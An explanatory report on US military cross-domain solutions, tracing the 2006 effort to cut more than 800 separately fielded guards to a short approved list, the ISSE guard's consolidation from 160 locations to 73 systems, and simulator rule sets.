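# The Spread of Separately Fielded Cross-Domain Solutions in US Military Networks

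## What a cross-domain solution is and when it counts as a point solution

A cross-domain solution (CDS) is a controlled interface that lets people access computer networks with different security policies, or move data between them. The US military uses them mostly to connect its unclassified, Secret and Top Secret networks. For a long time, individual programs and commands bought their own devices, wrote their own rules for what could pass, and sought their own approvals. Since 2006, the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies have tried to replace many of those devices with a short list of tested products and a few shared services. AI laboratories now face a related choice when they limit what can leave the networks that hold their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and staff then ask for exceptions.

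### Why the networks are separate, and why data crosses anyway

US officials mark information Secret when its disclosure could seriously damage national security, and Top Secret when the damage could be exceptionally grave. The military uses a separate network for each level: NIPRNet for sensitive but unclassified traffic, SIPRNet for Secret, and JWICS for Top Secret intelligence. Each is a security domain, meaning a network or system with one security level, one policy and one authority in charge.

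Domains can differ in more than classification level. *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions (CDS)*, a Pentagon briefing (Adam, 2024), counts the CENTRIXS networks that carry Secret data releasable to foreign partners as separate domains from SIPRNet, even though SIPRNet is also Secret. Its examples of domains include one as small as the data bus inside a vehicle.

The case for separate networks is that software sometimes fails. A single file server holding both Secret and unclassified documents would have to keep them apart every time, even with careless users or an intruder on the system. Separate cables and machines are cruder but much harder to defeat. They also stop malicious code on the unclassified side, which has gateways to the internet, from reaching the machines that hold secrets.

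But very little military work stays inside one level. Commanders need to share a picture of the battlefield with allies who have no access to SIPRNet. Parts of a weapon system that run at different levels have to exchange commands and status reports. Classified systems take in time signals and satellite positioning data from outside. *Cross-Domain Solutions 101*, from the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), which builds cross-domain products, makes the stronger claim that a lack of information sharing was a key reason behind the attacks of September 11, 2001.

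When no approved electronic route exists, people tend to carry the data across by hand. Mohseni (2025), in *DISA Citadel receives cross-domain solution authorization, extends software transfer capability to customers*, describes staff burning CDs to move data between unclassified and classified systems. His employer, the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs the military's shared networks, now offers users of its Citadel software-development service a cloud-based CDS instead. Adam lists fewer spills, infections and thefts through removable media among the reasons to install a CDS. A CDS should therefore often be compared with carrying discs by hand, and only sometimes with a completely isolated network.

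A CDS connects networks of different security levels, whereas a firewall, with which it is easily confused, usually connects networks of the same level. A firewall usually allows traffic by default and blocks some of it, mainly based on each packet's source, destination and service. A CDS blocks everything by default except a few permitted transfers. Instead of forwarding network packets, it extracts the content, a message or a file, and decides whether to pass it to the other network. The US government also runs its own testing program for CDSs, whereas commercial testing is enough for a firewall.

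### Access, transfer and multilevel solutions

The Pentagon's main rulebook, *Cross Domain (CD) Policy* (2015), usually cited as DoDI 8540.01, covers three types of cross-domain solution (CDS).

An access solution lets someone at one workstation use several networks without moving data between them. Keystrokes and mouse movements go down to the lower network, and a picture of the screen comes back up. An analyst can read an unclassified web page in one window and a Secret report in another, but can't paste from the report into the page. According to Adam, access solutions account for the largest number of units deployed.

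Transfer solutions move the data itself, in one direction or both. They account for most of the difficulty in this field, because a transfer from high to low deliberately releases data from a classified system.

A multilevel solution keeps data of different classifications in one store. Every item has a label, and users see only what their clearance and their network allow. AFRL treats this as a special case of transfer, which is reasonable because, as Adam notes, such a store usually works with a transfer CDS that changes an item's label when the item moves to another level.

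Transfer solutions include one-way data diodes and guards. A diode fixes the direction of travel, typically in hardware, such as an optical transmitter on one side and only a receiver on the other. A diode pointing from unclassified to Secret protects secrecy very well because nothing can come back down, but it does not stop a malicious file from going up. A diode pointing the other way will pass any secret that someone feeds into it. A guard inspects each item against a rule set, the configured list of formats, fields, values and destinations that it may let through. Guards often work in both directions, though an owner can configure one for a single direction, and designers can combine a guard's filters with a diode.

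### One message through a guard

Suppose a supply unit on SIPRNet has to tell a civilian trucking company when to collect a load. The unit's database holds the shipment number, depot, pickup time and weight, which are unclassified, and the name and location of the receiving unit, which are Secret. The guard belongs on the Secret side because the Department of Defense requires each CDS to sit on the "controlling domain", the network that takes the greater risk and so enforces the stricter policy.

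1. **Format check.** The sending program hands the message to the guard. The guard compares it with the one message type that the rule set permits on this route: five fields, in a fixed order, with nothing extra. A message with a sixth field fails, whatever the field contains.

2. **Field rules.** The guard then tests each value. The shipment number must have eight digits, the depot must be on a list of thirty, and the pickup time must fall within the next two weeks. The destination must be the trucking company's approved address. If the database has added the receiving unit's name by mistake, the guard blocks the message, or deletes the name if the rule set provides for that.

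3. **Search for hidden content.** In a short text message this means little more than looking for unprintable characters. Office documents and images are far worse, since they can carry earlier edits, author details, embedded files and program code. Filters look for secrets that the sender can't see and for code that might attack the receiving system.

4. **Human review, where required.** The fifth field is a free-text remark, and no list of permitted values can cover ordinary prose. The Department of Defense calls the remedy "reliable human review": someone who knows the subject opens the item and judges whether it meets the release policy. The policy asks for this where a particular CDS can't do the job alone. A designer in a hurry would simply drop the remarks field.

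5. **Release.** The guard passes the approved content to the unclassified side, with the right marking, and sends it to the one destination that the rule set names.

6. **Log.** The guard records the message, the decision and the sender. Where people review items before transfer, the Department of Defense wants an audit trail good enough to trace each one back to its originator.

The guard checks only whether a message fits its rules, and a message that fits them can still be harmful. A disloyal clerk could encode a unit's location in a series of eight-digit shipment numbers, all of which would pass the format check. Tighter rules reduce how much can be leaked this way, but they leave more rules to maintain. For example, the guard could compare the numbers with a list of real shipments.

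A rigid guard can also block legitimate messages. If the trucking company changes its software and needs a sixth field, the guard will stop every message until someone rewrites the rule set and gets the change approved. A guard configured this closely for one program's messages is nearly useless to another program, even when both own the same model. This partly explains why programs ended up with their own guards.

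### Who runs it, and for whom

A point solution is a CDS that an organization fields for one program, site or pair of networks and runs itself. The term in official texts is now "point-to-point CDS". DoDI 8540.01 uses that term without defining it, but DISA's *Defense Information System Network Connection Process Guide* (2023) defines it as a CDS that an organization buys, installs and manages inside the authorization boundary of its own network. That boundary covers the equipment that the organization's own official has accepted responsibility for.

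DoDI 8540.01 does define the two alternatives. An enterprise service is an automated capability, running on one or more CDSs, that a central provider offers to many users and applications. An enterprise-hosted CDS is an in-between case, a point-to-point device that a central provider manages and that other users may be able to share with little or no modification.

The trucking guard could be any of these. If the supply command buys it, puts it in its own server room and has its own administrators patch it, it is a point solution. If DISA takes over the same guard and runs it for the command, it becomes enterprise-hosted. If the command instead buys nothing and asks DISA to carry its messages on a guard that already serves other customers, the command is using an enterprise service. The model of guard and the rule set could be identical in all three arrangements. Whether a CDS is a point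 solution depends on who runs it and for whom, so you can't tell from the product's name.

DoDI 8540.01 requires components to use an existing enterprise service or enterprise-hosted CDS when it meets their need. They may use a point-to-point device, or another organization's existing CDS, only when no enterprise solution does. The Department of the Army's *Army Cross Domain Solution as a Service Policy* (2025) applies the same idea to the cloud by requiring units that want a commercial cloud CDS to go through one Army agency or obtain a waiver from the chief information officer. The memo describes the Army's current infrastructure as "bifurcated and not standardized", ten years after the Pentagon-wide preference took effect. It does not cover on-premises and tactical devices, so many of the Army's own guards fall outside its rule.

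The boundaries are less clear than the definitions suggest. DISA's guide also says that point-to-point devices belong to organizations that "cannot use" a central provider, but it gives a procedure for customers who decline a provider's offer, so being unable to use one can't be part of the definition. Some enterprise services are open to every authorized user of the connected networks, while others serve a single community such as geospatial intelligence.

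Tactical equipment is the hardest to classify. DISA counts a guard built into an aircraft or a ground vehicle as a kind of point-to-point CDS. Adam puts tactical devices in a separate category and keeps "point to point" for local installations elsewhere. DISA's reading fits the plain meaning better, since such a guard serves one platform and its owner runs it. But two officials using different definitions could each count the same fleet correctly and report very different numbers of point solutions.

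### Four things a count can mean

The "number of cross-domain solutions" in the US military can mean at least four different things, and public documents often don't specify which. Anyone who cites the more than 800 items that officials listed in 2006 first has to determine which meaning applies.

A *product* is a guard's design, identified by name and sometimes by version. An *installed device* is one copy of a product in a rack, vehicle or ship. An *authorization* is an accountable official's formal decision to accept the risk of a particular use. A *flow* is an approved stream of data, such as the pickup messages to the trucking company. One guard can carry many flows, which DISA's guide calls channels.

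Here is an invented example, in which a military command owns three products.

| Product | Installed devices | Authorizations in force | Flows per device | Total flows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guard A | 25 | 25 | 4 | 100 |
| Guard B | 10 | 10 | 7 | 70 |
| Guard C | 5 | 5 | 6 | 30 |
| All | 40 | 40 | | 200 |

The command could truthfully say that it has 3, 40 or 200 cross-domain solutions.

The example has as many authorizations as devices because it follows DISA's usual rule, under which each device needs its own ticket (its entry in the approval register) if it differs from the others in configuration or location. But DoDI 8540.01 allows a single authorization to cover many identical devices, for example in vehicles or training systems, if they share the same mission, hardware, software, configuration and flows, and the owner tracks every copy. If the ten copies of Guard B qualified, the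 command would still have 40 devices but only 31 authorizations. An unused spare would add another device without adding a ticket.

Tickets also accumulate over time. A DISA ticket number, such as 1234-0001-001, has three parts that identify, in order, the organization's configuration, the individual device, and the version of the ticket. Adding a flow to a device normally produces a new version, and DISA closes the old one once the new one is in operation. Suppose the command adds one flow to each of five guards. It now has 205 flows but still has 40 devices and 40 open tickets. Counting every ticket ever issued would give 45.

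Centralizing can make the device count misleading. Suppose a central provider moves the 30 flows from the five copies of Guard C onto one machine. The device count drops from 40 to 36, which could be reported as a ten percent cut in cross-domain solutions, but the same 200 flows still cross between networks under the same rules.

A count also depends on which devices and networks it includes. A total that includes access solutions will be much larger than a count of guards alone. No single public register covers all cross-domain solutions. DISA's approval process covers networks up to Top Secret, while devices that connect to the more tightly held intelligence networks follow separate rules from the Director of National Intelligence.

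Which unit to count depends on the problem being studied. The number of products matters for testing and shared weaknesses, because a flaw in Guard A's code exposes 25 devices at once. The number of devices matters for patching, because each device has to be patched. Reviewers spend most of their time on authorizations and changes to them, so those are the units for measuring their workload. For leaks, the most relevant number is probably flows, because each of the 200 flows has a set of rules that somebody wrote and could have gotten wrong.

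## The 2006 inventory of more than 800 items

On July 10, 2006, John Grimes, the Pentagon's chief information officer, and Dale Meyerrose, his counterpart under the Director of National Intelligence, set up the Unified Cross Domain Management Office (UCDMO). Its job was to bring order to cross-domain solutions across the US military and the intelligence agencies. The office began with a staff of five, an inventory of more than 800 items, and instructions to reduce the number of mechanisms in operation to 24.

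The July date comes from Marianne Bailey, who was directing the office by 2008. A November 2006 report by the Information Sharing Environment, an interagency program that Congress created in 2004, instead dated the launch to March 2006. Grimes and Meyerrose did not sign the charter until March 1, 2007, according to Route Fifty's *DOD, spy agencies expand sharing plans* (2007). Most likely the work began informally before the charter was signed. Similarly, Adam notes that the office's present-day successor, the National Cross Domain Strategy and Management Office (NCDSMO), had been operating under the National Security Agency (NSA) since 2017, two years before a joint memorandum formally created it.

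### An order to get down to 24

Grimes and Meyerrose seem to have chosen 24 by judgment. They wanted enough mechanisms to cover what both communities needed, but few enough to avoid much duplication. The target wasn't firm, since in March 2007 Meyerrose spoke of roughly 20 basic solutions, with exceptions where necessary.

The Pentagon had tried an approved list before. In the Department of Defense memo *Secret and Below Interoperability (SABI)* (1997), Assistant Secretary Emmett Paige Jr. told the NSA to publish the products and configurations that organizations could use to link Secret systems to unclassified ones. The military services and agencies had to keep to that list, and anyone running an unapproved link had until the end of fiscal year 1998, about eighteen months, to comply. Paige's reasoning, which would have applied equally well in 2006, was that a link between one organization's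 Secret system and an unclassified one affects every other organization on the Secret network, so its owner can't treat it as a local matter.

It is unclear how many organizations met the 1998 deadline. Bailey wrote ten years later that organizations had made many of their existing connections on mission need alone, without enough thought for protecting the networks, so the earlier list can't have solved much of the problem. Edward Bryant, the UCDMO's chief technical director, said that an earlier Pentagon working group on cross-domain solutions had achieved some coordination between agencies but failed because it lacked high-level authority, according to Route Fifty's *CDMO will make you a believer* (2007).

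The UCDMO had no power to set policy either. It relied on the backing of Grimes and Meyerrose, and program managers were slow to take it seriously. Bryant said that more of them were now bringing in their devices for approval and telling his staff, "We didn't know you were serious."

### From more than 800 items to 15

The office's five people could hardly review 800 items, so its leaders asked the chief information officers of the major agencies for full-time staff and for experts to join a temporary team. By September 2007 the office had 30 people. The team found that it first needed a common vocabulary for the two communities, and the office published one in January 2007.

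The team then cut an initial list of more than 800 "items believed to be CD products," as Bailey called them, to 15 in three months. She didn't say which three months, but Bryant put the list at about 14 in March 2007, so the team had probably done most of the cutting by then.

Bailey described the criteria only as fairly simple, but Bryant said his colleagues asked each program manager what their device did that a product already on the list could not. If the device added nothing useful, it stayed off. He also said that he had yet to meet a program manager who could explain in detail which information had to cross between the networks, and why. Bryant was promoting his office's work at a trade show, so he may have exaggerated. But if he was even partly right, many owners were running guards without knowing exactly what those guards needed to let through, which made it impossible to write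 a tight rule set.

Version 2.1 of the baseline list, from July 2007, had these entries:

| Category | Products | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer | DSG, DTW, ISSE, MDDS, Radiant Mercury, Smart.neXt, TDX, TGS, TSABI OWT | 9 |
| Access | DTW, HP NetTop, Janus, MDDS, MLTC, Secure Office Thin Client | 6 |
| Multilevel | ML Chat, TNE | 2 |

That makes 17 entries but 15 products, because DTW and MDDS each appear twice. DTW, the DoDIIS Trusted Workstation, is an access product for intelligence analysts. *Solving the Cross-Domain Conundrum* (Koelsch, 2013) explains that it also had guard software in the background for passing information between networks. Koelsch, an Army colonel, wrote the paper at the Army War College.

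To join the list later, a product had to fill a gap in the list, significantly extend an existing capability, or lower its cost. It also had to complete certification testing with no findings of concern and come with at least three years of support. In March 2007 Bryant said that none of the approved filters could handle streaming data. This gap was one reason a program with an unusual need might still want its own device.

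Point solutions continued under the baseline. The office approved each product for a specific job, such as connecting a Top Secret network to a Secret one, and let customers use it either as a point solution or as part of an enterprise service. A command could therefore buy and run its own copy of a listed guard. The office was limiting the variety of guards and hoped to move customers to shared services afterward.

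The office sorted the 785 or more rejected items into categories such as research, development, legacy devices and cross-domain tools, and queued them for a later effort. It also listed products that owners would have to replace within a few years. That list was a forerunner of today's sunset list, which names products that existing owners must replace and that nobody may newly deploy.

### What the 800 counted

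A count of cross-domain solutions can refer to products, installed devices, authorizations or flows. The 800 items come closest to products, but only loosely. Somebody believed each item was a product, but some turned out to be research or development projects, which may never have carried a real message, and others were tools that the team did not consider complete solutions. The list may also have included the same guard under several program names or version numbers, though Bailey didn't say so.

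Some items may not have been equipment. The office's definition of a cross-domain mechanism included manual transfers, and the introduction to Government Computer News' *Web extra*, an August 2008 interview with Bailey, counts "sneakernet", carrying discs between networks, among cross-domain solutions. Even when a solution was a device, it was becoming harder to say where it ended. Mark Morrison, the chief information assurance officer of the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), told a March 2007 roundtable that officials were giving up the word "guard" because it suggested a single box with a network card on each side. In Government Computer News' *Protecting and sharing data* (2007), he explained that their risk reviews now reached back to the computer where someone first labeled the data.

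Published accounts of the reduction also disagree about its size and speed.

| Account | Starting point | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meyerrose in Route Fifty, March 2007 | Hundreds of systems | About 20, plus exceptions (planned) | Not given |
| Bryant's talk in Route Fifty, March 2007 | Some 800 systems | About 14 | Still under way |
| Bailey, 2008 | More than 800 items believed to be products | 15 | Three months |
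| Government Computer News, August 2008 | More than 800 approved entities | About two dozen, plus a handful of exceptions | Five years |

The last two conflict the most. The August 2008 article is an interview with Bailey, but its figures come from the interviewer's introduction, not her answers. The UCDMO was then two years old, so a five-year reduction would have to include its predecessors' work. The baseline may have grown to "about two dozen" since July 2007, or the interviewer may have mistaken the target of 24 for the result. The introduction also describes all 800 as approved, which goes well beyond Bailey's wording. Her own account is more reliable, since she ran the office and her total of 15 matches the July 2007 list product by product.

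Even if Bailey's figures are right, going from 800 products to 15 doesn't mean that the military removed 98 percent of its cross-domain devices. A product left off the list could still be in use. Morrison said in 2007 that officials were reducing the number of types, and that in theory there could be just as many devices afterward. If a hundred programs replaced a hundred different guards with a hundred copies of Radiant Mercury, the number of products would fall by 99 and the number of devices wouldn't change.

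That would still be worth doing, because testers could examine one product thoroughly instead of a hundred superficially, though any flaw they missed would be in every copy.

Bailey's answers in August 2008 are the best evidence that the 800 items were never a census of installations. She said her office had begun "deep dives" to capture all the cross-domain systems in operation across the intelligence community. Two years after they had started cutting the list, then, officials were still finding out what was installed. An item on the original list could stand for a guard installed at 160 locations, as ISSE was at its peak, or for a prototype that nobody ever fielded. The figure of 800 is therefore neither a minimum nor a maximum for the number of devices in use.

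### How many devices are installed

No US agency appears to have published a total for installed cross-domain devices. Adam gives no total either. He reports a strong push by authorizing officials to move point-to-point devices to central providers, but he doesn't say how many devices have moved or remain. The Department of Defense's *DoD IT Enterprise Strategy and Roadmap* (2011) has a table of the department's IT holdings that lists 67,246 servers and more than 772 data centers, but not cross-domain devices. An internal count probably exists, at least for the networks that DISA oversees, because each device there normally needs its own ticket.

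The Air Force Research Laboratory reports that SecureView, an access solution it developed, has more than 16,000 users across the federal government. Even if ten people shared each computer, that would be 1,600 computers, so the government as a whole almost certainly has more than 1,000 cross-domain solutions if access solutions are counted. The figure is weak evidence for 2006, because SecureView was first deployed in 2011, and it doesn't include guards.

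The largest public number for guards comes from a company that sells them. BAE Systems (2014) claimed "more than 700 worldwide deployments" of its XTS Guard when it announced that DISA had chosen the product for its enterprise service. The company did not say whether a deployment meant a device or a site, or whether the count included guards that customers had since retired. Some of the customers were not American, so the US military's share could be far below 700. BAE Systems' *Cross Domain Solutions*, a product page for the current version, claims only "hundreds of deployments" and lists coalition partners and foreign militaries among the users.

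Adding BAE's 700 to the 160 locations that CSIAC, a Pentagon information center, gives for ISSE at its peak, with an allowance for other transfer products, would not produce a reliable total. The two figures use different units, cover different customers, and may describe different years. A total above 1,000 for US military guards is plausible, but no public evidence comes close to establishing it.

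### Why programs kept building their own

In 2008, Bailey attributed the number of devices to organizations developing them in isolation, each for its own application. Each device needed its own upkeep, and each community had its own security standards and its own officials to approve connections. Newcomers who needed to move data between networks had nowhere to go for help, so they often built yet another device.

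All these devices went into the Pentagon's certification process, where, Bailey wrote, the wait for approval to operate reached one to two years. A wait that long gave programs a reason to share a guard that had already passed, but they couldn't reuse one they didn't know about, and before 2006 no common list of reusable products covered both communities. Even after waiting two years, a program could end up with a device that didn't meet its need.

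Research projects also overlapped. Bailey's office collected the two communities' requirements into a list of 31 capabilities, including email, chat, video conferencing and the detection of hidden content. It compared the list with the research under way and found that most projects aimed at the same five or six requirements. Nobody was coordinating the projects or tracking them centrally.

Bailey had an interest in this explanation, since her office was the proposed solution, and she gave no figures for the money wasted. Morrison, who worked for a different agency, described the same history of isolated systems, each with its own separately built and maintained interfaces. He also favored shared services, except for tactical units, which need the device where they use the information.

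Harsh criticism of the programs would be unfair, because for most of the period in which the 800 items accumulated, they usually had no shared service to use. As late as August 2008, DISA and the DIA had only started to deploy shared services, which Bailey described as serving "several customers". Without a shared service, a program manager who refused to build a separate device could realistically only carry discs by hand or leave the data where it was.

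The Department of Defense's 2011 roadmap for all of its information technology gave a broader explanation. The department had historically paid for technology to meet the needs of individual projects, programs, organizations and facilities. Its fiscal 2010 technology budget of more than $37 billion had over 5,800 separate funding lines. This way, a program can pay for its own guard out of its own line. A guard that also served four neighboring programs would cost it more, and the neighbors would get most of the benefit.

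Local control over requirements made this worse. The Pentagon has a joint process for deciding what the forces need, but according to the roadmap, people in local organizations set the requirements for most technology purchases. Those people might not know about the department's shared services or feel obliged to use them. Contracting officers then had to buy something that fully met the stated requirement without unnecessarily exceeding it at extra cost. Read strictly, that rule discourages them from buying a guard with spare capacity for other programs unless the requirement includes those programs.

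In the roadmap, the department also blamed the low price of computer hardware, which let many offices buy and run their own. That cause fits guards less well, because they have never been cheap. Koelsch says that cross-domain solutions are among the most expensive computing systems on the market, that an enterprise-level one costs hundreds of thousands of dollars to buy and field, and that organizations usually keep contractors to maintain them and adjust the rule sets. If programs kept buying separate guards at those prices, they must have found sharing guards even harder than paying for them.

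Koelsch's own explanation starts earlier, when engineers design the systems that a guard will later connect. Suppose the Army fields a program that displays the positions of friendly vehicles on a map, with one copy on the unclassified network and another on SIPRNet. Each copy works on its own, but then a commander asks to see the unclassified vehicles on the Secret map. The program now needs a guard, plus a converter on the Secret side to turn the guard's output into a format the map's database can read. If unclassified users also need releasable tracks from the Secret side, the program needs a second converter and a way to keep the two databases consistent. If the designers had planned for this, both copies would have used a standard format that an ordinary guard could check. Because they didn't, the guard has to be customized to handle the mismatch, which makes it of little use to other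 programs.

In Koelsch's view, the Pentagon's own certification rules let this happen. The Joint Chiefs' instruction on data exchange between systems did not require a program to declare exchanges between copies of the same system on different networks, so a program could pass even if those copies could not communicate. Program managers could put off the cross-domain requirement until the system was in use, and by then a custom guard was often the quickest fix.

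Even a perfect baseline list would not have removed this cause, because having fewer guards to choose from doesn't make the systems on either side of them compatible. Koelsch nevertheless credits the UCDMO with making solutions more uniform and lowering the government's overall costs, though he doesn't give a figure for the savings.

Officials also disagreed about how hard the change would be. Bailey thought moving to a centralized approach would take a major cultural change, but the 2011 roadmap rated the cultural barriers to a shared cross-domain service as low and the technical risk as medium. It rated the cultural barriers to a standard approval process as high, which is closer to her view. The low rating for the shared service looks optimistic, given how many local buyers would have had to give up control of their own devices. The department wrote in the roadmap that it wanted using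 the service to be an easier decision, in money and risk, than building and defending a local solution. Five years after the UCDMO's founding, the department still had to persuade programs to use the shared service instead of their own guards.

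## ISSE Guard: one product at 160 locations

The Information Support Server Environment (ISSE) guard was on the July 2007 baseline list, so it was one of the few products the UCDMO wanted programs to share. Its history is unusually useful because insiders published both the number of systems and the number of flows those systems carried.

Most of that history comes from Gwin and Barrett's *Cross-domain Transfer* (2016). Both worked in the AFRL office that develops, installs and supports the guard, Gwin as ISSE's deputy program manager and Barrett as its systems engineer. The article, which ends with the program office's phone number, appeared in a journal issue devoted to AFRL's own work, and AFRL also handled technical management of the center that publishes the journal. Gwin and Barrett had little reason to misreport an inventory, but they did have reason to choose comparisons that favored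 the guard.

### From one kind of message to a shared guard

In 1988 the Rome Air Development Center, a New York laboratory that later became part of AFRL, released a guard for US Air Forces in Europe. The USAFE Guard only passed on threat updates. The laboratory renamed it ISSE in 1995, the year it was first accredited.

At the time, an ISSE installation connected two points and handled one transfer method, such as email or a folder where users dropped files. Version 3.4 let several organizations share a guard between two domains, and version 3.6.1 extended this to more than two. Gwin and Barrett don't date either version.

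Suppose three organizations at one base each want to send files from SIPRNet to an unclassified network and to a coalition network, for a total of six flows. With the 1995 design, they need six installations, one for each flow. With version 3.4, they can share one guard for each destination, so they need only two. With version 3.6.1, a single guard can handle all six flows.

Gwin and Barrett say version 3.6.1 counts as "enterprise" in today's terms. The label describes what the software can do, so a command that runs it only for itself still has a point solution.

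The shared guard keeps its users' traffic apart by giving each flow its own path. In the 2015 design, as Gwin and Barrett describe it, a central component sits on the boundary between the networks, and a proxy server on each network handles email, file transfers and web pages. The installers set up a one-way path, which ISSE's engineers call a thread, for each direction of transfer, so a two-way exchange needs two threads. Threads run in parallel, and each can have its own security policy. When a filter catches a file, ISSE moves it from the queue to a reviewer's inbox.

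Organizations can share an ISSE guard without sharing a rule set. This makes sharing much easier to accept, since they don't have to agree on what may pass. But moving ten flows onto one machine can still leave ten sets of rules to maintain.

The program office also added functions when users asked for them, which gave programs with unusual needs less reason to build another guard. No approved filter could handle streaming data in 2007, but by 2014 ISSE was carrying 12 channels of video to participants in a military exercise in Norway and Germany, with a delay of under half a second. Other added functions copy databases between networks, or split files larger than ISSE's 2-gigabyte limit and reassemble them on the receiving network. ISSE started by transferring threat updates, and by the time of the article it could transfer more than 140 file types.

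### Who paid for the sites and ran them

Each host unit set its own filtering criteria, and ISSE enforced that unit's security policy. The program office surveyed the site, installed the guard, trained the local administrators and ran a 24-hour help desk. Sites paid an annual support fee that included one visit a year. Gwin and Barrett do not state the amount of the fee or the price of an installation.

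Under the shared arrangement, one organization houses the guard, employs one or more full-time administrators, and can charge the other organizations to use the guard. A small unit then pays a user fee instead of paying for installation and staff who know how to run a guard.

The Air Force also paid contractors centrally. In June 2009 it gave the defense company ITT a $49.9 million contract to add features, maintain existing guards and install new versions, according to Washington Technology's *ITT to support Air Force server environment* (2009). That amount was a ceiling, and Defense Industry Daily's *USAF Awards ITT $49.9M Contract to Upgrade Cyber Security System* reported that the Air Force had committed only $439,000 at that point. The Air Force later raised the ceiling to $59.9 million, by which time the contractor was Exelis, which ITT had spun off in 2011.

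A five-year, $66 million contract followed in December 2018. ASDNews' *Peraton Awarded $66M USAF Cross Domain Technology Follow-on Contract* (2018) reported that it covered both ISSE and X-ARBITOR, the successor AFRL was developing. The Air Force opened the work to competition but received only one offer, according to HigherGov, a site that tracks federal contracts.

The cost per site can't be calculated from public figures, because a site's support fee wasn't the whole cost of its guard and the central contracts combined upkeep with research. The contracts also don't show central spending falling as the number of ISSE systems fell. Consolidation may still have saved money, since the 2018 contract also paid for work on a second product. But much of the cost of a guard is in developing and testing the software, and the program has to do much the same work for 70 systems as for 160.

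### Fewer systems, more flows

Gwin and Barrett put the peak at 160 operational locations but don't date it. AFCEA's notice of the increased contract, *Exelis Receives Research and Development Contract Modification*, mentions "120 operationally deployed systems". The notice is undated but can't be older than Exelis's 2011 spin-off. A September 2015 inventory found 73 systems with 734 threads.

The 73 systems carried 734 flows, an average of about ten each. Only the totals are public, so some systems may have carried two flows and others dozens. If every flow were one direction of a two-way link, there would be 367 such links.

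The 160 locations could have held more than 160 systems, since one ISSE customer had 18 systems at seven sites. The comparison with the peak therefore needs some care.

Gwin and Barrett summarize the change as 46 percent fewer systems carrying 298 percent more data. They don't give the starting figures, but a fall from 160 to 73 would be 54 percent. They may have counted from a different date, when there would have been about 135 systems. Or they may have mistaken the share that remained for the size of the fall, since 73 is 46 percent of 160.

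It's also unclear what "data" means here. My best reading is threads rather than gigabytes, because the claim directly follows the thread count.

On that reading, the earlier systems carried between 184 and 246 flows in total, depending on whether 298 percent is the increase or the new level. That is between one and two flows for each of the 135 to 160 systems, which fits a product that began with one transfer method per installation.

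The conclusion holds however those percentages are interpreted. The number of flows could have fallen along with the number of systems only if the 160 locations averaged more than 4.6 flows each (734 divided by 160). Some locations may have reached that with version 3.4, but a group made up mostly of older installations could not have averaged that many. Most likely, the number of systems roughly halved while the number of approved routes between networks rose, perhaps to three or four times the earlier number.

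A shared guard probably encourages this. Once the guard is installed and has an administrator, adding another flow costs far less than buying another guard, so requests that nobody would have funded before become affordable. But demand for data was growing anyway, and the ISSE figures don't show how much each cause contributed.

More flows don't necessarily mean more danger. A new flow may replace someone carrying discs between networks, and a full-time administrator may look after a guard better than a unit that treats it as a side job. There are also fewer machines to patch. But the networks had probably become more connected, and reporting only the drop to 73 systems would suggest the opposite.

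Gwin and Barrett prefer to count threads, which they consider a realistic estimate of the capability ISSE delivers. Counting threads is convenient for a program with a shrinking number of installations, but someone worried about leaks would also want that count.

### What consolidation saved

The article's best evidence on savings comes from one unnamed organization that replaced 18 point-to-point systems at seven sites with three enterprise systems at three sites. Gwin and Barrett report that this cut hardware by 50 percent. They also claim savings in engineering support, licensing, power and administration, but give no figures. Their broader argument that joining a shared system saves money on installation and staff is plausible, but they offer no data to support it.

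The organization cut its systems by 83 percent but its hardware by only half, so each new system needed about three times as much equipment as an old one.

After the change, the organization transferred more than one billion files a year. That is about 32 files every second, so automated filters must approve or block nearly all of them. Gwin and Barrett attribute the faster transfers to both consolidation and software upgrades, since the organization did them at the same time. They don't say how many files it transferred before the change.

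They concede one major disadvantage, which is that a failure of a shared system affects many organizations at once. They then call the concern minor, though whether it is depends on what the files are for. For the organization in their example, assuming evenly spread traffic and no spare capacity, one failed system would have stopped about 6 percent of transfers before the change and a third afterward.

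Consolidation also did little about ISSE's chronic problem of hardware going out of date, though it reduced the number of machines to replace each time. A major version took several years to develop, test and certify, and its operating system, Oracle's Solaris, ran only on certain machines. Those machines could already be near the end of support by the time the version reached the field. An outside study looked at moving ISSE to a different operating system, but the program office decided to stay with Solaris because the move would have taken a lot of money and staff, and hardware ages under any operating system. The office was also trying to run ISSE inside SecureView, AFRL's access solution, which uses ordinary PC hardware.

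### ISSE in 2025 and 2026

The Air Force was still paying to support ISSE in this period. AFCEA's *Air Force Awards Systems Contract* describes a $52.6 million order to Arcfield, initially funded with fiscal 2024 money, to maintain and develop both ISSE and X-ARBITOR until April 2029. Again, there was only one offer. The order includes sales to Australia, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom.

In August 2026 AFRL still listed ISSE Guard among its products, beside X-ARBITOR, which it calls the next-generation transfer solution. X-ARBITOR joined the government's baseline list in 2021, and AFRL's *X-ARBITOR* (2021) says it keeps a compatible interface for applications built around ISSE, including database copying. Customers can therefore change guards without rewriting everything that depends on them. The number that have switched is not public, and no inventory of ISSE systems or flows appears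 to have come out since September 2015.

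## Rule sets written program by program: flight simulators and Navy guards

Units that share an ISSE guard can each keep their own rules, so having fewer guards doesn't mean having fewer rule sets. The engineers who built guards for the Air Force's flight simulators published a series of conference papers that show how much work a single rule set takes. Most of these engineers worked for Northrop Grumman or other contractors on the program, so they were describing their own product.

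The program, Distributed Mission Operations, links simulators at different bases so that crews can train together without flying. According to *Training Credibility in Cross Domain Events* (Chapman and Valle, 2012), it held 2,251 training events in 2011, up from 349 in 2004, and most of them crossed between security domains. An accurate simulator contains classified details about the aircraft it models, and the crews in the other simulators may not be cleared to see them. If everyone trained at the lowest common classification level instead, the crews of the more highly classified aircraft would practice tactics that don't account for what their aircraft can do.

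### What the simulators send each other

The simulators exchange short standard messages called protocol data units. An Entity State message describes an aircraft or other object, including its type and position. A Fire message reports a shot, a Detonation message reports the explosion, and an Emission message describes radar beams. Signal messages carry the crews' voices. A 90-minute event can easily produce more than four gigabytes of logs.

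The guard sits at the more highly classified site. It can block a message, pass it unchanged, or "guise" it by altering some fields before release. *Cross Domain Rule Set Verification Tools and Process Improvements* (McElveen, Liedy and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of a rule that finds every Fire message from platform A and changes the shooter to platform B. The other crews still see the shot but attribute it to the wrong aircraft. Typically, only about ten message types are allowed through.

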